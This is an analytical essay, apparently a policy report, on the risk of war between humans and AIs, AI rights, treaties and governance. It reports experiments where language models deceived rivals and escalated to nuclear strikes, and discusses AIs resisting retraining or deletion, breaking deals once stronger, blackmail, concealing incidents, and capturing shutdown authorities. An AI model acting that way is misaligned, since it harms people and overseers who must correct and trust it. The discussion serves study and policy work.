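Humans and AIs both do best if both sides limit the war, but limiting it is a disaster for a side that does so alone. With these numbers, it makes sense for a side to limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

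The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can reach that confidence without talking if there is an obvious place to stop, which he called a focal point. A coastline is one, because crossing water is a clear step, whereas advancing another mile on land is not. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is another.

A focal point usually works because both sides have something similar to lose. A country that spares its enemy's civilians hopes that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or prisoners to protect. Their data centres may be in human cities, so humans could not attack the machines without endangering people. Goldstein fears that a war between humans and AIs could become total even if both sides wanted to limit it.

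That may be too pessimistic. Humans and AIs would both need power stations and communication cables, and an agreement not to attack them would be easy to understand. Keeping it would be harder, because cutting the power is one of the few ways humans could stop an AI they could not otherwise reach.

### Where the model fits badly

The bargaining model works best for opponents of comparable strength. If an AI were 99 percent certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the model would still predict a deal, but humans would get only about 1 percent of what is in dispute. Goldstein excludes such cases, comparing them to people stepping on anthills. In *Genesis* (2024), former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie warned that AIs acting as practically independent political, diplomatic and military powers could replace the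 balance of power with an unfamiliar imbalance. They reasoned that order among states has depended partly on the players being roughly equal.

The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker, but humans are divided into states and companies that want different things. A company that shuts down a resisting AI gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Powell notes that rival factions within a country may fight when they cannot trust one another to share the gains, even if a united country would have kept the peace. A deal with AIs could fail for the same reason. A promise from one of the Hugging Face agents, for example, would not have bound the rest.

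Better information does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it had concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* adds that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from 1943 largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would hold. Many people would probably have the same doubt about a deal with an AI that had lied to its developers. Yet even long wars caused by such distrust often end in a negotiated settlement.

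Goldstein's analysis therefore identifies conditions that would make war more likely, but does not show how likely it is. *War Is in the Error Term* questions whether the theory can explain individual wars, comparing the task to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

Experiments can at least show how present models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's action with a more violent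 one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and a few games included strategic nuclear attacks. The models also tried to deceive each other without being told to.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no time limit, but only 33 percent of those with one. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. This matters for any AI that knows when its owner plans to switch it off, because it also faces a deadline.

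The bargaining model predicts that a side with poor prospects will accept a smaller share, and these language models did not. But the games gave them less reason to compromise than a real crisis would. Every game had a winner, decided by a knockout in 86 percent of cases and otherwise by the final balance between the players. The language models played characters based loosely on Cold War leaders, against other models, not people. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since changed its training considerably.

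Payne also describes an earlier study in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by models in repeated games where each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them, and Claude adapted to its opponents. Whether an AI would honour a settlement may therefore depend heavily on who trained it.

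### Growth caps, citizenship and an AI state

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. Better tests and realistic war games would help the two sides agree on who would win. Limits on the growth of AI abilities would reduce the incentive for a preventive attack. In the two-year example, humans would no longer gain by attacking if the AI's chance of winning rose to no more than 0.6, instead of 0.9. The AI could still become much stronger, as long as it did so slowly enough. But competing companies and countries would have to observe the limit, and someone would have to measure the AI's abilities, which is hard to do.

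Goldstein suggests supplying the missing focal points by separating civilian AIs from military ones and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. A territory would give AIs something to lose, which might make them more cautious, but it would also give them a base that human inspectors might find difficult to enter. Under another proposal, adapted from an idea the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, humans could announce in advance which computing centre they would destroy for each city that AIs destroyed.

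Citizenship in existing countries could make AIs loyal to those countries instead of to an AI nation. But a country would first have to decide what counts as one citizen. If every copy of an AI had a vote, a system could win an election by copying itself. If all the copies shared one vote, citizenship would give them almost no influence, and they might not value it enough to keep the peace.

Goldstein also suggests a democratic AI state, because democracies have almost never gone to war with one another. Political scientists disagree about the reasons, and every democracy they have studied consisted of humans. Elections restrain a government partly because voters have different interests and can replace leaders who start a damaging war, but a million copies of the same model might all vote the same way. Elections also wouldn't solve the problem of shifting power, because neighbours would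 still fear a democratic AI state that was about to become much stronger than them.

### Trade as a reason for peace

A different remedy would give AIs rights but not votes. The law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to retrain or delete it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

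| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off would not be very credible, because humans would be worse off if they honoured it. A contract not to attack would not be very credible either, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

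Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could order either side to pay if it broke the agreement. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack.

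That result depends on the trade lasting. If each trade had just a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, each side could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, and a surprise attack would again look better. Real trade might be worth far more than these figures, but an AI that expected humans to revoke its rights soon would have little reason to wait for the profits.

The AI must also continue to need something from humans. Salib and Goldstein think it might, even if it became better than humans at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its own computing time for something more valuable. But if it were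 short of energy, it would compete with humans for something they need to live, and might do better to take it from them.

Even in the best case, mutual attack is a stable result as well as peace, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

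### Would rights give AI political power?

An AI that can own property can become rich and could then buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that this is a serious concern, but think it applies only to AIs of moderate power. Humans could still control a weaker AI after giving it rights. Rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to defeat humanity with little loss to itself, and in that case, they write, "we are dead either way". They think conflict with a moderately powerful AI is almost certain without rights, so granting rights should at worst delay it. The delay would make things worse if the AI used the time to become unbeatable.

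To prevent that, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, copy themselves freely, or invest in weapons or political influence, and they would have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but point out that foreign companies and immigrants can make contracts in the United States even though they cannot vote in federal elections.

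This scheme would help courts deter AIs from breaking the law, because an AI with money and customers would have something to lose.

The claim that rights can only delay a conflict is much weaker, because it relies on payoffs that make conflict almost certain. If training can give AIs scruples about seizing power, as Thorstad thinks possible, many of them might never attack. Granting them rights would then create wealthy competitors to humans in order to prevent a war that was already unlikely.

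It would also be hard to separate economic power from political power. An AI could obey a ban on political donations and still employ half the people in a town, and the mayor would take its wishes seriously. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans could take the rights back after a serious attack, because public opinion would unite against AI. But by then many people might depend on AIs for their wages and medicines, and would have good reasons to oppose taking the rights back.

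Property rights could bring back the problem of shifting power. If trade made AIs richer and stronger every year, humans who expected to lose a later war would have a reason to start one now. Property rights would therefore need to come with a limit on the growth of AI power, and humans would have to enforce that limit while they were still strong enough.

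## Why prepare for such scenarios before they are close?

Some preparations, such as limiting the growth of AI power, would have to come early. But no AI is close to running a union of states, and anyone who prepares for that now may be solving the wrong problem. Whether preparing now is worthwhile depends partly on how much time is left, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

### When might such AI exist?

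Most forecasters predict when AI will match people at their jobs, which is only a rough guide to when it could govern them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

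The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures come to roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

The group behind *AI 2027* expects it much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Companies would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

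Recent experience suggests that the survey's dates are too late. When it opened, the best AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months generally took between six and eighteen.

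Before an AI could govern, people would also have to give it the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. The three researchers also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by leading AI agents.

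If Kapoor and colleagues are right, many years could pass after an AI is first able to run a ministry before any ministry depends on one. But institutions that are slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to prepare for it, so the delay isn't a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms of institutions, and they call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence.

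### Is there time to wait for a warning?

Waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose preparation takes eight years, and warnings of two, six and twelve years are equally likely. Only the twelve-year warning is long enough, so waiting fails in two cases out of three.

Early work helps even if it doesn't finish the job. If people did three years of the work in advance, five years would remain, and a six-year warning would be enough. Waiting for the warning before doing the rest would then fail in only one case out of three. To also be safe with a two-year warning, they would have to do more than six years of the work in advance.

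Eight years would be quick for an arms-control treaty. Gas killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed an agreement against using chemical weapons in war, but it left them free to make and store them. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA, states negotiated for 12 years before they adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. It came into force in April 1997, more than 16 years after those negotiations began, once 65 states had ratified it and a commission had prepared the organisation that would carry out inspections. John Walker, who took part, counts from 1972 in an article for Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2022), which brings the total to 25 years. Chemists had also understood these weapons for decades, but nobody has that kind of understanding of superintelligence.

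Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have lasted more than ten years. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in a UN weapons convention failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's rules require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one. Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and the states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

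A scare can speed up an international agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But their diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958, so when their leaders wanted a deal, much of the work was already done.

Starting early doesn't guarantee success. In 1946, three years before the first Soviet nuclear test, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under UN control. It and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms, and an arms race followed. Draper sees this as a lost chance for lasting peace.

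### Why the warning might come late

The Hugging Face break-in alarmed specialists, but a warning is useful only if governments prepare in response. By the time the evidence persuades everyone, it may be too late to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse compare waiting that long to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

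Even close observers can miss a sudden change. In August 2026, the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used implied less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. That November, they estimated from figures published by METR that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by at least that much. If AIs or companies concealed incidents, as Cotra fears, the warning would come even later.

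Slow changes are easy to miss because no single step looks alarming. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

Better monitoring could partly replace early preparation. If it lengthened the warning in the example from six years to nine, waiting would fail in one case out of three. Three years of early work would bring the same improvement. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing whether AI can do research on its own.

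### Which problems can people leave until later?

Someone could accept all this and still think misalignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They might argue that if the first superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and any other preparations will be useless. If it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. They also see little need for most people to prepare now for nanotechnology or for technologies that reshape human preferences, since both will probably come late.

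Some dangers may arrive before an AI that could help with them. A president could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and any later superintelligence would then belong to the president. In other cases, the danger comes after the chance to prevent it has passed. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could influence how many drones they build later. People elected or appointed before superintelligence arrives may still be in office when it does, and they may not have time then to learn what they need to know.

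MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into ten years, while people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. If events in the twentieth century had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that with only a day to decide, the American response would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

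Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because the winner will have no reason to share. If a country had a 20 percent chance of gaining everything and an 80 percent chance of getting nothing, most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share. If the value of a share is its square root, for instance, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2.

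But the winner could break the agreement, just as a growing AI could break a deal with humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible, and suggest that AI might enforce them. That could give the AI the same role as Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing system in *AI 2027*.

They also think that rapid growth could make a global government more likely, either because one country or coalition outgrows all the others or because the major powers want to avoid a race. With no competing states and AI to preserve it, such a government's constitution could last an extremely long time. Detailed rules for a particular superintelligence can probably wait until people know what it is like, but work on what a world constitution should allow probably needs to start sooner, because its drafters might have only months to write it.

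### Permanent losses and growing dependence

People can correct most political mistakes. Voters can replace a bad government, and even a conquered country may regain its independence. If an AI took over permanently, people would have no second chance to prevent it, so a precaution could be worth taking even if it would probably prove unnecessary.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the danger ever arises, and that early work reduces the chance of being unprepared for it from two thirds to one third. The early work then prevents the disaster with a probability of

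0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01

Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point. If the harm would be a permanent loss of 500 units, preparing saves 5 units on average and is well worth it. If people could repair the damage with 20 units, preparing would save only 0.2 on average, and waiting would be better.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the loss being permanent. Human regimes often end because their supporters change their minds. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and regularly replace its AI workforce with fresh copies. A permanent regime is therefore plausible if the state is fully automated, but much less so if it still needs human officials.

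Even a loss that people could reverse in principle might become too expensive to reverse. The social scientist David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

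Political dependence on AI could follow this pattern. A country that uses AI to run its electricity grid can keep some old power stations open and pay people to practise running them. If it closes the stations, rebuilding them will take years, and the engineers who knew how to run them may have retired. Preventing dependence is therefore likely to be easier than reversing it, but a country that prevented all dependence would give up most of the benefits of AI.

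The first half of the dilemma is a reason to wait, because people who can't foresee the harms may protect the wrong things. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to change. Spare power stations would be useful whether the AI rebelled, broke down or became too expensive.

### Would a weak AI agree to more than a strong one?

The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in 2010 that an AI might cooperate with humans while it is weak, because an attempt to seize power would probably fail. Suppose it would get 30 percent of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by seizing power, and nothing if it tried and failed. It would do better to cooperate as long as its chance of success was below 30 percent. It might accept inspections in return for computing time when that chance was 10 percent, but it would have no reason to once the chance rose to 50 percent.

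Draper draws on this idea in proposing a universal peace treaty that states would sign before a superintelligence exists.

Such cooperation might not last, because a growing AI could break its promise once it expected to win. An AI planning to do so would behave as well in the meantime as one that meant to keep its promise, so people could learn little about its intentions from its good behaviour. An early deal is most useful if it gives people something they can keep, such as knowledge of how the AI works or time to build systems that don't depend on it.

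### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Nobody has seen an AI try to govern a country, and each scenario depends on guesses about the technology, its goals and how people will respond. A plan based on one set of guesses could waste money or make another outcome worse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that hopeful and fearful visions of AI both tend to treat it as a separate species. If they are right, governments that prepare to bargain with "the AI" may neglect the companies and officials who use it.

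Early plans can also depend on predictions that have little to do with AI. In 2020 Draper hoped that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, expected between about 2025 and 2035, would create an opportunity for the peace treaty. Researchers in California achieved one version of that breakthrough, a "burning plasma", in 2021, but no such treaty followed.

Bales answers the general objection with a comparison to the US space agency, NASA. Its engineers study mission failures that are plausible enough to be worth exploring, without first proving that any of them will happen. This is a good reason to investigate AI scenarios, but it gives less support to expensive action, because nobody can test a world government run by AI the way NASA can test a valve and count how often it breaks.

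MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a well-informed person in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's major challenges. They therefore recommend general improvements in decision-making, such as giving civil servants access to the best AI models and training in how to use them. These could help with problems nobody has thought of yet. But putting more AI into government could increase the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

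### Does this distract people from present harms?

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics had in mind harms such as biased software and deepfake pornography. Some add that talk of extinction helps technology companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from what they are doing now.

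*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this objection on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

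The participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be, though not every experiment used all three measures. The threatening headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points.

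One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the threatening headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where all the groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

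The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. They are weaker evidence about what happens after months of alarming news, or in institutions with fixed budgets. If a parliamentary committee spends an hour on superintelligence, it has one less hour for faulty welfare software, even if its members care equally about both.

Dramatic warnings may also fail to persuade. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships or mental health. Steckler has a similar worry about policymakers.

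Work on present harms can sometimes also prepare us for later ones. Bales argues that separate harms could add up to a catastrophe by making one another worse. For example, AI might reduce wages, make cyberattacks more common and spread disinformation. Lower wages would reduce tax revenue, making it harder for a government to protect hospitals from the attacks, and citizens who distrusted the news might ignore official instructions during an attack. Better-protected hospitals and better journalism would help now and make a later breakdown less likely. But they would do little about a treaty that put one AI in charge of every country's chips, so some work on distant scenarios will still compete with present needs.

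### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

Suppose someone claims that there is a one in a billion chance of AI destroying a future that would otherwise contain 10¹⁶ people. The expected loss is

10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10 million lives

A simple calculation would justify almost any expense to prevent a large enough disaster, even with little evidence that it will happen. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. But someone else could claim, with equally little evidence, that the precautions would cause the same disaster.

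The argument that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth any sacrifice is particularly dangerous in politics. A leader could use it to demand permanent emergency powers, or a world government that nobody may leave. People could lose control of their governments because of measures meant to protect that control.

The objection defeats arguments that depend entirely on tiny probabilities and enormous future populations. But many researchers don't think the probability is tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If early work removed only a thousandth of that risk, it would save an expected 400,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, not counting future generations.

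Both figures are still guesses. The researchers have no track record of predicting extinctions, and early work might not reduce the risk at all or might even increase it. The figures justify spending money on research, training and backup systems, as people do on insurance, but not giving up elections.

### Could early rules make things worse?

A rule written before people understand a technology may last longer than it should. Governments have left the Outer Space Treaty effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, although private companies now launch most satellites. Such a rule can also miss what matters most. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, focused mainly on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared the following year, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which they could do only because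 the law was still a draft.

Early rules could also favour whoever is powerful when governments write them. Large AI companies can afford to comply with expensive requirements that would keep out competitors.

These are reasons to prepare without settling the details. Officials can study the technology, keep non-AI systems working and practise for emergencies without committing to any rule. Governments can also give a law an expiry date, or make a conditional promise that applies only if tests find a specified danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse like conditional promises because governments give up little if the danger never appears.

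But somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met, and current measurements are imprecise enough to dispute. METR's best estimate was that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. If a treaty required companies to stop when the pace of progress doubled, a company could cite the low end of that range and continue.

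## What could keep political authority in human hands?

A company can always dispute a measurement, so somebody needs the power to make the company stop. That power would have to reach every country and every large data centre to deal with rogue AI as well. But an AI or a small group that captured such an authority could use it to switch off everyone else's machines. A weaker authority would be less dangerous if captured, but it might be unable to stop a company or a rogue AI.

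In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give a reason for wanting a strong central authority. A superintelligence might discover weapons that are cheap to build and able to destroy humanity, and preventing anyone from building them could take surveillance and cooperation on a scale governments have never attempted. One option they raise is to favour paths of AI development that give a single actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. But nobody else could then stop that actor from using the advantage for other purposes.

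Sharing the power to shut down data centres among several states makes it less likely that an AI or a would-be dictator will seize that power, but more likely that a necessary shutdown will be blocked. Suppose five states each hold a key to a system that can shut down any large data centre. Each state has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of an AI or a would-be dictator, and a 20 percent chance of refusing to help when the world needs a shutdown. These numbers are invented, and the table treats the two risks separately.

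| Keys needed | Chance that captured states can misuse the system | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.03% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.05% | 26% |
| Five | 0.001% | 67% |

Two or three keys look sensible here, but only because the states fail independently. If all five followed the same AI adviser, and there were a 10 percent chance that it would try to misuse the system, the chance of misuse would be 10 percent however many keys the system needed. A body whose keys only let it turn computers off is also less useful to whoever captures it than one that can run power grids and command troops as well.

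### A peace treaty among states

Draper's Universal Global Peace Treaty, which Draper later developed with Elias Carayannis, would create hardly any new authority. A state would join by making a general commitment to peace and accepting at least one of five protocols:

1. Not to wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by superintelligence.
2. Not to wage conventional war on another state.
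3. Not to declare that a state of war exists.
4. To negotiate an end to its existing international conflicts.
5. To negotiate an end to its existing internal conflicts.

The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. The first two protocols would be enforced through sanctions, and then through military action with UN approval. The other three could be enforced only through sanctions, and the general commitment would be largely symbolic.

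The low entry requirement should attract members, but it also lets them promise very little. States hardly ever declare war now, so a government could accept only the third protocol and still attack a neighbour without a declaration. The UN is also a doubtful enforcer against the states most likely to build a superintelligence, because the United States and China can each veto military action in the Security Council.

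Draper accepts that the treaty cannot deal with non-state actors, so it would do nothing about AI agents that ignore courts. It is relevant to a superintelligent ruler only if it would influence the AI itself. Draper thinks a young superintelligence could take a widely supported treaty as evidence of what humanity wants, and might then question politicians who ordered it to start a war. The AI might also care, as governments do, about disapproval from other members of its community.

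The evidence for this comes from the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla's research on why Britain and the United States ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Officials acted partly out of self-interest and partly because they wanted their countries to look civilised. But these officials worried about public opinion, and an AI might not. An AI that learned from human writing would also know that the UN Charter forbids aggression and that states have fought many wars since signing it.

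Stories about well-behaved AIs helped make Claude less prone to blackmail, so it is reasonable to think that a text can change an AI's behaviour. But Anthropic chose those stories and trained the model on them. Developers who want an AI to respect a peace treaty would probably do better to train it to do so than to hope it finds the treaty persuasive.

### A treaty against building superintelligence

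In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

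An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half capacity, would reach the banned amount after

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. That would make a secret project very slow. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three more years of such progress, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 54 days.

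Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. If the research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor those. Unless the authority restricted research now, it would have to monitor more and more people later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that verification could become much harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

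Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would live under the monitoring for a long time before it prevented anything.

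The ban would also do little about AI that already exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can cause a catastrophe, or can automate much of AI research, governments have to control both how people run it and how they train new models. AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, so a treaty that covered only training might now come too late.

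### Who would control the agency?

Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, because a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect it to admit other powerful states later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers, proposes a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that serve for two years. Each member has one vote and no veto.

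Dismissing the agency's director takes a two-thirds vote of the council, so an AI that had captured the director could keep its ally in office with the help of six members. The director can also change the limit on training for 30 days without a vote if waiting would endanger security. This power is presumably meant for lowering the limit quickly, but the clause doesn't forbid raising it. In 30 days, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half capacity could perform about 130 times the banned amount of computation. The draft is presented as an illustration for experts to revise, and adding a sentence that allows the director only to tighten the limits would fix this flaw.

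The draft lets individual members, as well as the agency, enforce the treaty. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, even against a country that never signed. An AI that captured the agency would therefore still have to deal with every national government. Members promise not to retaliate for a justified strike, but countries outside the treaty have made no such promise, and a false report could start a war. The mistaken intelligence about a Chinese ship in 2026, which AI had helped to prepare, shows how such a report might arise.

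Under the treaty, a member may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters, and other countries may still attack it if it later tries to build a superintelligence. These rules are much stricter than the exit rules of an ordinary confederacy. They have to be, because a single country that left and kept pursuing superintelligence could defeat the treaty's purpose.

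### Could only a superintelligence keep order?

New technologies are giving small groups an unprecedented ability to cause harm, and Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, doubts that human governments can solve this problem. Some scholars have proposed mass surveillance, but Torres argues that the same technologies are weakening states' ability to enforce the law, so a state that watched everyone might still be unable to stop these groups. The only plausible solution Torres sees is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract.

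A supersingleton would keep order by giving up human rule, and it would have to work the first time. If developers cannot make a superintelligence reliably friendly, the supersingleton would be the ruler that people fear. If developers can build friendly systems, they could use them to help human police and courts instead, and that might work. States still enforce most of their laws seven years after Torres wrote, although AI agents can now break into companies' servers.

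Torres's more modest practical conclusion is that people should prioritize the control problem, the problem of making sure a superintelligence benefits humans. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge can agree with that.

### Keeping people in military decisions

Governments can also restrict AI's decision-making powers without creating a world authority. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. A broader understanding followed when Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

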